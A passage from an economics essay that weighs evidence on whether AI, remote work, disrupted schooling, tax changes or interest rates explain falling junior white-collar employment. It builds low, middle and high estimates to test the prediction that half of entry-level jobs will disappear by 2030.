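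The ADP study identifies juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use seniority labels, so a 24-year-old with a senior title can count as junior in the first but not the second. The ADP sample also covers only American companies, while the profiles come from four countries.

The comparison may also favour remote work because the remote-work measure records what employers offered, whereas the AI score is a language model's judgement of what AI could do. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the AI scores and found that even large ones would rarely make remote work look responsible for an effect of AI. But the errors in the 2023 scores are probably not random, since newer models give much higher scores to whole groups of jobs, such as paralegals and market research analysts.

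Lambert and Schindler also looked at companies that had actually advertised remote work in 2021–22. At these companies, the junior share of hires and the share of job advertisements open to people with little experience later fell by about 1.0–1.3 percentage points more than at companies with a similar mix of occupations. Lambert and Schindler had no equivalent record of which companies used AI. Earlier research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that companies with remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI afterwards, so part of the apparent effect of remote work could be an effect of AI.

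Remote work can't easily explain the losses in exposed jobs that people do on site. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists score fairly high on AI exposure, but few of them can work from home. The payroll study found that young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations even among jobs like these.

In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the two causes, remote work and AI, acted in sequence. Remote work accounted for 5% of American workdays in 2019 and 25% in May 2026. It made training harder and let companies recruit experienced people who live far away. It also moved office work into shared documents and support tickets, which software can read. AI could then take over routine work that remote teams had already separated from training.

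If Deming is right, the question of what percentage of the decline AI caused may have no single answer. Suppose a company would hire 100 juniors a year with neither remote work nor AI, 95 with only remote work, 95 with only AI, and 80 with both. Each change alone reduces hiring by five, but together they reduce it by 20. The other ten losses occur only when both changes are present, and any rule for dividing them between the two is arbitrary.

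### Education

Education changes the payroll estimate more than any other single control. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues hold the share of workers with degrees constant, the gap halves to 9.1 points and is only marginally significant. In their larger set of companies, with records starting in 2021, the gap falls from 19.3 points to 5.9 and is no longer significant.

College share could be a confounder, meaning a separate cause that is correlated with AI exposure. Recent graduates spent part of their education under pandemic restrictions, and employers may have found them less well prepared. If so, employers would hire fewer of them for any job that needs a degree. Those jobs also tend to have high exposure scores, so the drop in hiring would look like an effect of AI, and the smaller estimate would be the better one.

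But controlling for an occupation's share of college graduates could also remove some of AI's own effect. If AI replaces the codified knowledge that people learn from textbooks, it will do the most damage in jobs that hire people for that knowledge. Suppose AI halved hiring in every occupation that requires a degree and changed nothing elsewhere. A researcher who compared only occupations with the same share of graduates would find no effect, because no comparison would include both affected and unaffected jobs. The larger estimate, made without the control, would then be closer to the truth.

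The evidence that AI is the cause is mixed. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. This split appears among workers up to age 30, and problems at college can't explain much of it. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment fell overall and exposure made little difference, which looks more like a problem for graduates in general. However, no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, so the second group includes none of the least exposed jobs for comparison.

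Frank and colleagues add some evidence that recent graduates face a general problem, not one limited to jobs exposed to AI. In 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, recent graduating classes are under-represented in well-paid jobs as well as in exposed ones. The researchers also used 3 million course syllabuses to estimate how much each graduate's studies overlapped with tasks AI can do. Graduates with more overlap found jobs faster after ChatGPT's release, which counts against the idea that AI has made their knowledge worthless. But the differences are small, and students who choose such courses may differ from other students in ways that employers value.

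Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. That range is reasonable for the effect of the education control, but it doesn't set a lower limit on AI's share, because the remaining 9 points could also have other causes.

### Losses before ChatGPT

Exposed jobs began to lose ground before ChatGPT's public launch in November 2022. In the unemployment claims, exposed workers' risk started rising in early 2022 and levelled off after the launch. Frank and colleagues argue that if AI had caused the rise, it should have continued as more employers adopted the technology. The pattern is similar in the LinkedIn profiles, where graduates of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had, and the shortfall began months before the launch.

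When the researchers followed every class for the same number of months, 2023 and 2024 graduates whose first jobs were highly exposed to AI did not take longer than their classmates to find work. They had seemed to take longer because the data covered these classes for less time than earlier ones.

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), by New York Fed economists writing in Liberty Street Economics, finds that advertisements for jobs more and less exposed to AI also began to diverge before 2022. The gap showed no clear break after ChatGPT's launch and stopped growing after 2023. Under the article's test, an effect of AI would appear as the two groups moving together until the launch, followed by a lasting gap. In exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior posts moved roughly in parallel, although replacing juniors with AI should have reduced the junior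 ones more.

These results conflict less with the payroll records than they seem to. Advertisements measure recruitment, so a constant gap in advertisements can accompany a growing gap in employment while the youngest group shrinks. An equal cut in junior and senior recruitment also reduces employment most in the youngest group, as in the invented occupation. And the parallel decline may depend on the definition of "junior". Lambert and Schindler also used Lightcast advertisements but looked at the experience employers asked for. The share of advertisements for people with three years' experience or less fell further in exposed occupations than in others.

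The ADP records that go back to 2018 also show a large swing before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. Lockdowns probably explain much of this, since they closed workplaces where people do in-person jobs. The relative position of exposed jobs then fell by about 30 points up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide the fall into two parts:

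*30-point fall = 13 points back to the old level + 17 points below it*

By November 2022, exposed jobs were roughly back to their pre-pandemic level. If the decline had been only a return to normal, it should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years. This is good evidence against the claim that the payroll study recorded only the end of a boom.

It answers Frank and colleagues less fully, because a cause that began in early 2022 could have kept reducing exposed jobs after they passed their old level. Given the length of the decline, Brynjolfsson and colleagues think lasting changes that affect young workers are a more likely explanation than a temporary downturn. They list AI, disrupted schooling and remote work as possible causes.

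### Technology hiring, taxes and a slow job market

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and job postings for software developers dropped sharply after peaking in early 2022. If a correction in technology hiring were the main cause, the losses should be concentrated in that sector. But leaving out computer occupations barely changes the payroll gap, and leaving out technology companies reduces it by less than three points.

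A broader version of the argument is that offices of all kinds hired too many people in 2021 and then stopped hiring. This could push the number of young workers below its earlier level, because someone hired at 23 in 2021 is now about 28 and may still hold the job. If so, exposed jobs should have unusually many workers in their late twenties. The ADP records don't show this, since employment at ages 26–30 has also grown more slowly in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed.

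A change in tax law made software developers more expensive at about the same time. From the 2022 tax year, Section 174 of the US tax code required companies to deduct the cost of domestic research, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers would previously have owed no tax on profits. Under the new rule, it could deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year, so it would have had a taxable profit of $900,000.

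Frank and colleagues list this rule as a possible cause, but they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. It may well have reduced hiring at young software companies. It can't explain much of the decline among receptionists or customer service staff, and it gives employers no obvious reason to prefer experienced developers, who earn more. The payroll gap has also kept widening since July 2025, when Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research.

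The American job market has also had little hiring and little firing. When workers stay where they are, few jobs open up, and people who don't yet have one suffer most. Young workers also fared worse than older ones after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when AI wasn't the cause. A slow market therefore explains why young people in general are struggling, but not, on its own, why those in jobs exposed to AI have done so much worse than other young people.

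AI does not seem to have caused the general slowdown either. The Federal Reserve note *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) finds no reduction in total job advertisements at companies or in industries that use more AI. There could still be losses in particular occupations, because a company could advertise fewer jobs exposed to AI and more of other kinds.

### Why November 2022 is a poor starting date

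In a natural experiment, an event changes conditions for one group at a known time, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and researchers compare that group with another before and after the event. ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 gives researchers an exact date for such a comparison, and the product spread quickly. But a difference between the years before and after the release could also come from the interest-rate rises or the new tax rule, which had started earlier that year, or from remote work, which had spread well before then.

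The release also raised public awareness of AI more suddenly than it changed what AI could do. Frank and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Companies adopted AI later than the release, and Deming notes in Forked Lightning that only 5.4% of US firms had adopted it by early 2024.

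Employers might have left posts empty because they expected AI to fill them, even before they could use it. But this would not explain losses that began in early 2022, unless employers foresaw ChatGPT. There is also some evidence that expectations alone don't change hiring much. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans accordingly.

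Deming suggests May 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, as a better date. The payroll gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, so on that view most of it appeared too early for agents to have caused it. The gap has not grown noticeably faster since, though a year may be too short to judge, particularly if companies needed time to adopt agents. Attributing the full 19% gap to today's AI still requires explaining how it reached 15% so soon after the release.

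The within-company estimates became significant only in 2024, which fits AI's timing better, but they also shrank the most when the researchers revised their data.

### Data that would separate the causes

The causes make different predictions about what should happen next, and about where:

| Main cause | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Interest rates | Junior hiring recovers as borrowing gets cheaper, whether or not a company uses AI |
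| Remote work | Hiring recovers on teams that return to the office and stays low on scattered ones |
| Disrupted schooling | The losses follow the affected classes as they age, and later graduates do better |
| Pandemic overhiring | Hiring returns to normal once companies have lost their surplus staff |
| AI | Hiring falls furthest where employers hand over juniors' tasks, including on office-based teams |

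National totals can't test most of these predictions because several conditions change at once. The ideal data would follow individual workers and employers every month, recording each worker's age and occupation, who works remotely, when the employer began using AI for each task, and how the company pays for its expansion. Meng and Chen also want to know whether the employer replaced each person who left, which would distinguish a company that leaves junior posts unfilled from one that dismisses young staff. Researchers would need to measure AI use before the hiring decision, since a company that is already cutting jobs might buy AI afterwards.

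Even then, companies that adopt AI would differ from those that don't, so researchers would still need something that made some companies adopt earlier by chance, such as the contract dates in the Copilot study.

Much of this information exists in separate places. ADP has records of whom its clients employ, payment companies have records of which firms buy AI, and job advertisements show where remote work is offered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot combine these sources because ADP removes employers' identities before sharing its records. ADP could instead match its clients to records of AI use and give researchers the combined data without the employers' names.

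## A worked estimate, and what "half" would require

Nobody knows how much of the recent fall in junior employment AI has caused, so an estimate for 2030 has to start from assumptions rather than a trend. The estimate below covers entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States. Most of its illustrative inputs come from published ranges, and nobody has measured any of them for junior staff. The result is the range between the low and high cases, and the middle case is not a forecast.

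### The headcount and the inputs

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 14.3 million people aged 20–24 had jobs in 2025. Of these, 26.3% worked in management and professional occupations and 22.2% in sales and office occupations, for a total of 7.0 million white-collar workers. The count falls to 5.3 million if sales jobs, which include cashiers, are left out, or rises to 9.0 million if teenagers are added.

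Sloan (2025) made a rough count in *What do people do all day?* on the day the Axios column appeared, guessing that a tenth of the 40 million people in professional and related occupations were entry-level, so half would be two million jobs. Half of 7.0 million is 3.5 million, or about a quarter of all jobs held by people aged 20–24. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, objects in *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026) that most entry-level jobs are not knowledge jobs. That is true at these ages, but barely true if sales and office work count as knowledge jobs.

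Three inputs come from the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. In these scenarios, AI reaches 20%, 30% or 50% of all tasks in 2030. Dividing those figures by the white-collar share of employment, 62.4%, gives 32%, 48% or 80% of white-collar work. Adoption is 20%, 40% or 60%.

The third input is the share of AI use that automates, set at 50%, 75% or 90%. The first two have some basis in current behaviour, since about half of the use of Claude's chat app and about three-quarters of its use through the API looks like automation. The 90% figure is for a world in which agents are the norm. Where AI only assists, the estimate assumes that it saves a third of the time, the median expectation in the researchers' survey of US adults.

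The estimate uses demand elasticities of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 and assumes that wages make up half the price of white-collar services. The scenario model also uses a value of 0.5, but it measures how spending shifts between tasks across the whole economy, so it is not evidence about demand for legal advice or bookkeeping.

The last input, the junior factor, measures how much harder the losses fall on beginners. A factor of 1 spreads them evenly across ages. The payroll estimates of Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't give an exact value, because experienced workers show almost no gap and dividing by a number near zero gives a meaningless ratio. But the gap at ages 22–25 is 2.6 to 3.7 times the gap at ages 26–30, depending on the sample, so 3 is a reasonable high value, though not an upper limit.

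The calculation has five steps:

*work done with AI = exposed share × adoption*

*hours saved = work done with AI × (automated share + ⅓ × assisted share)*

*white-collar jobs left = (1 − hours saved) × (1 − hours saved ÷ 2)^(−elasticity)*

*entry-level jobs left = (white-collar jobs left)^(junior factor)*

*entry-level jobs lost = headcount × (1 − entry-level jobs left)*

The third line is the earlier demand formula, adjusted for a price that falls only half as fast as labour time. The fourth line uses the junior factor as an exponent rather than a multiplier. The two methods give nearly the same result for small losses, but a multiplier of 3 would turn a 40% loss of white-collar jobs into a 120% loss of junior ones, which is impossible.

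In the middle case, AI is used for 19% of white-collar work (48% × 40%). Three-quarters of that use automates the work, so employers save 16% of hours. The price of the work falls by 8%, customers buy about 9% more of it, and 91.3% of white-collar jobs remain. Squaring 0.913 gives 0.834, so about 17% of entry-level jobs are lost.

### Low, middle and high cases

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
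| Entry-level headcount | 7.0 million | 7.0 million | 7.0 million |
| Share of white-collar work exposed | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| Adoption | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Demand elasticity | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Junior factor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *Hours saved* | 4% | 16% | 45% |
| *White-collar jobs lost, all ages* | 1% | 9% | 37% |
| *Entry-level jobs lost* | 1% | 17% | 75% |
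| *Number of entry-level jobs lost* | 80,000 | 1.2 million | 5.2 million |

"Lost" here means fewer jobs than there would be without AI, whether employers dismiss people or never hire them. The estimated loss ranges from too small for any survey to detect to well above Amodei's figure.

The formula's white-collar losses are about twice those in the scenario model, which are 0.5%, 3.9% and 21.5% assuming much the same AI. One reason is that the formula treats white-collar work in isolation. In the model, AI makes the whole economy richer, and people spend some of the extra income on work that still needs a person. Applying the same junior factors to the model's losses gives entry-level losses of 0.5%, 8% and 52%. The choice of formula can matter as much as any of the inputs.

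The inputs tend to move together. If AI becomes capable enough to do 80% of white-collar work, employers will probably adopt it faster and supervise it less. Several high values are therefore more likely to occur together than if the inputs were independent, so it would also be wrong to treat the low and high cases as equally unlikely extremes that nearly cancel out.

The next table starts from the middle case, with its 17% loss, and changes one input at a time.

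| Input changed | Entry-level loss at the low-case value | Entry-level loss at the high-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share (32% or 80%) | 11% | 28% |
| Adoption (20% or 60%) | 8% | 25% |
| Junior factor (1 or 3) | 9% | 24% |
| Demand elasticity (1.5 or 0.5) | 9% | 23% |
| Automated share (50% or 90%) | 13% | 19% |

Exposure and adoption matter most, as they do in the scenario model, but the junior factor matters nearly as much and researchers have studied it far less. The distinction between automating and assisting matters least here, because assistance also saves hours. This ranking could understate the distinction's importance, since in the payroll records young workers have fared worse mainly where people use AI to automate.

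Changing the headcount doesn't change the percentage, but the number of jobs lost in the middle case ranges from 0.9 million if sales jobs are excluded to 1.5 million if teenagers are included. If the demand elasticity is above about 2.1, white-collar employment grows in the middle case.

### Combinations that would halve entry-level jobs

Starting from the middle case, only the junior factor could bring the loss to 50% by itself, and it would have to rise from 2 to 7.6. With the other inputs unchanged, the loss would be 44% if every employer used AI for everything it could do, and 29% if customers bought no extra work.

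No two high values are enough to bring the loss to half either. High exposure and high adoption together bring it to 44%, and adding a junior factor of 3 or an elasticity of 0.5 takes it past half. So the claim is true only if at least three of these inputs turn out badly for juniors, or one goes well beyond the high case.

The table below shows what share of white-collar work people would have to do with AI, or hand over to it, for half of entry-level jobs to disappear. It assumes that three-quarters of that use is automation.

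| Junior factor | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 80% | 91% |
| 2 | 43% | 54% | 69% |
| 3 | 31% | 41% | 56% |
| 5 | 20% | 28% | 41% |

For comparison, the share is 19% in the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues and 48% in their extreme one. If losses are spread evenly across ages, even the extreme scenario falls far short of eliminating half of entry-level jobs. With a junior factor of 3, it reaches that level unless demand is quite elastic.

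The model's own 21.5% fall in cognitive employment gives a similar result. Half of entry-level jobs would disappear if the junior factor were about 2.9, which is close to the ratio between neighbouring age groups in the payroll records. Amodei's figure is therefore roughly what the extreme scenario would mean for beginners if they continue to fare that much worse than everyone else. The substantial scenario would produce that figure only if almost all of the losses fell on beginners.

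Half of entry-level jobs is about 3.4% of all white-collar jobs, less than the 3.9% fall in the substantial scenario. If employers made the whole reduction by not hiring beginners, entry-level jobs could fall by half while total white-collar employment hardly changed. Payroll data since 2022 show large losses among workers aged 22–25 and almost none among those over 30, which looks more like this pattern than an even spread across ages. But employers would probably find it harder to keep limiting the cuts to beginners as AI takes on more work, because the tasks it takes over will increasingly be those of experienced staff.

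### Does half of entry-level jobs mean 10–20% unemployment?

The October figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the labour force at 170.7 million and the number of unemployed at 7.1 million, or 4.1%. Suppose that 3.5 million entry-level jobs disappear and everyone who would have held one keeps looking for work without success:

*3.5 million ÷ 170.7 million = 2.0 percentage points*

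Unemployment would rise to 6.2%. That is an overestimate, because some of these people would take other jobs and others would stay in education.

Unemployment of 10% would mean 10.0 million more unemployed people than in October, and 20% would mean 27.1 million more. Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would account for at most 3.5 million of them. If the other 6.5 million to 23.6 million were all white-collar workers who were either teenagers or aged 25 or over, their jobs would make up 7% to 24% of the remaining white-collar jobs.

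A wider definition of "entry-level" could close part of the gap. There are 29.9 million white-collar workers aged 20–34, and if half of them lost their jobs, unemployment could rise to nearly 13%. But many people in their early thirties manage entry-level workers. For the loss of half of entry-level jobs to raise unemployment to 20% on its own, "entry-level" would have to cover 54 million jobs, more than half of all white-collar employment.

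The two parts of Amodei's claim could both come true, but losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would not by itself raise unemployment to the range he forecasts. Both could happen in something like the extreme scenario, where unemployment reaches 11.9% because about 20 million cognitive jobs disappear, most of them held by experienced people. His unemployment forecast therefore implies job losses among mid-career workers too. Even the bottom of his range would be slightly above the peak after the 2008 financial crisis, when the annual rate stayed just below 10%.

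If half of these young workers lost their jobs and all kept looking, unemployment among them would exceed 50%. ITIF quotes Senator Mark Warner betting that unemployment among recent graduates will reach 30–35% before 2028. That is higher than Amodei's 10–20%, but it refers to a much smaller group. A rate of 35% among young white-collar workers would add only a percentage point or two to national unemployment.

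### The pace that "half in five years" implies

The one-year end of Amodei's range passed in May 2026, and young people's employment in exposed jobs had not come close to halving. Losing half over the full five years means a steady fall of 12.9% a year, because 0.871 multiplied by itself five times is 0.5. The payroll records of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which run from November 2022 to June 2026, give these annual rates for workers aged 22–25:

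| Measure | Change a year |
|---|---|
| Half in five years | −12.9% |
| Employment in the two most exposed quintiles | −3.2% |
| The same, relative to less exposed jobs | −5.7% |
| Relative to less exposed jobs, July 2025 to June 2026 | −5% |
| Employment in all occupations | −0.5% |

The required pace of decline is four times the observed fall in exposed jobs and more than twice their relative fall. The required pace has also risen since Amodei made the prediction. Even if the whole relative decline since July 2025 counts towards the half he predicted, jobs would still have to fall by about 15% a year from June 2026 to May 2030.

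Extending the 5.7% to May 2030 gives a shortfall of 36%, but this is not a forecast of lost jobs. The shortfall is relative, so it can grow without any exposed jobs disappearing. If exposed employment stayed flat while other employment rose by 3% a year, the shortfall would reach 20% after seven and a half years. The gap since 2022 also includes any effects of interest rates, remote work and disrupted schooling, which may not continue at the same strength.

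A single permanent cut in hiring can also keep shrinking the youngest group for about four years before the decline stops, so a forecaster who saw only the first three years would project further decline when it was about to end.

To halve the number of 22–25-year-olds by Amodei's deadline without layoffs, employers would therefore have had to halve their intake by about May 2026. If they wait until May 2028, they will have to hire no beginners for two years. Employment in this age group could still fall by half late in the period, but the fall would have to be abrupt and would probably involve dismissing junior staff, which the payroll records have not shown so far.

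None of this rules out a sudden break, because AI's abilities and its adoption can rise together and multiply each other. In the extreme scenario, both follow S-shaped curves. Working through the equations of Korinek and colleagues gives the share of white-collar work done with AI as about 2% in mid-2026, 7% in mid-2027, 19% in mid-2028, 37% in mid-2029 and 48% at the start of 2030. A forecaster in that scenario who measured AI use perfectly from mid-2026 to mid-2027 and extended the trend in a straight line would predict only 20% by the start of 2030. That is less than half the share the scenario reaches, and almost exactly the share in the substantial scenario.
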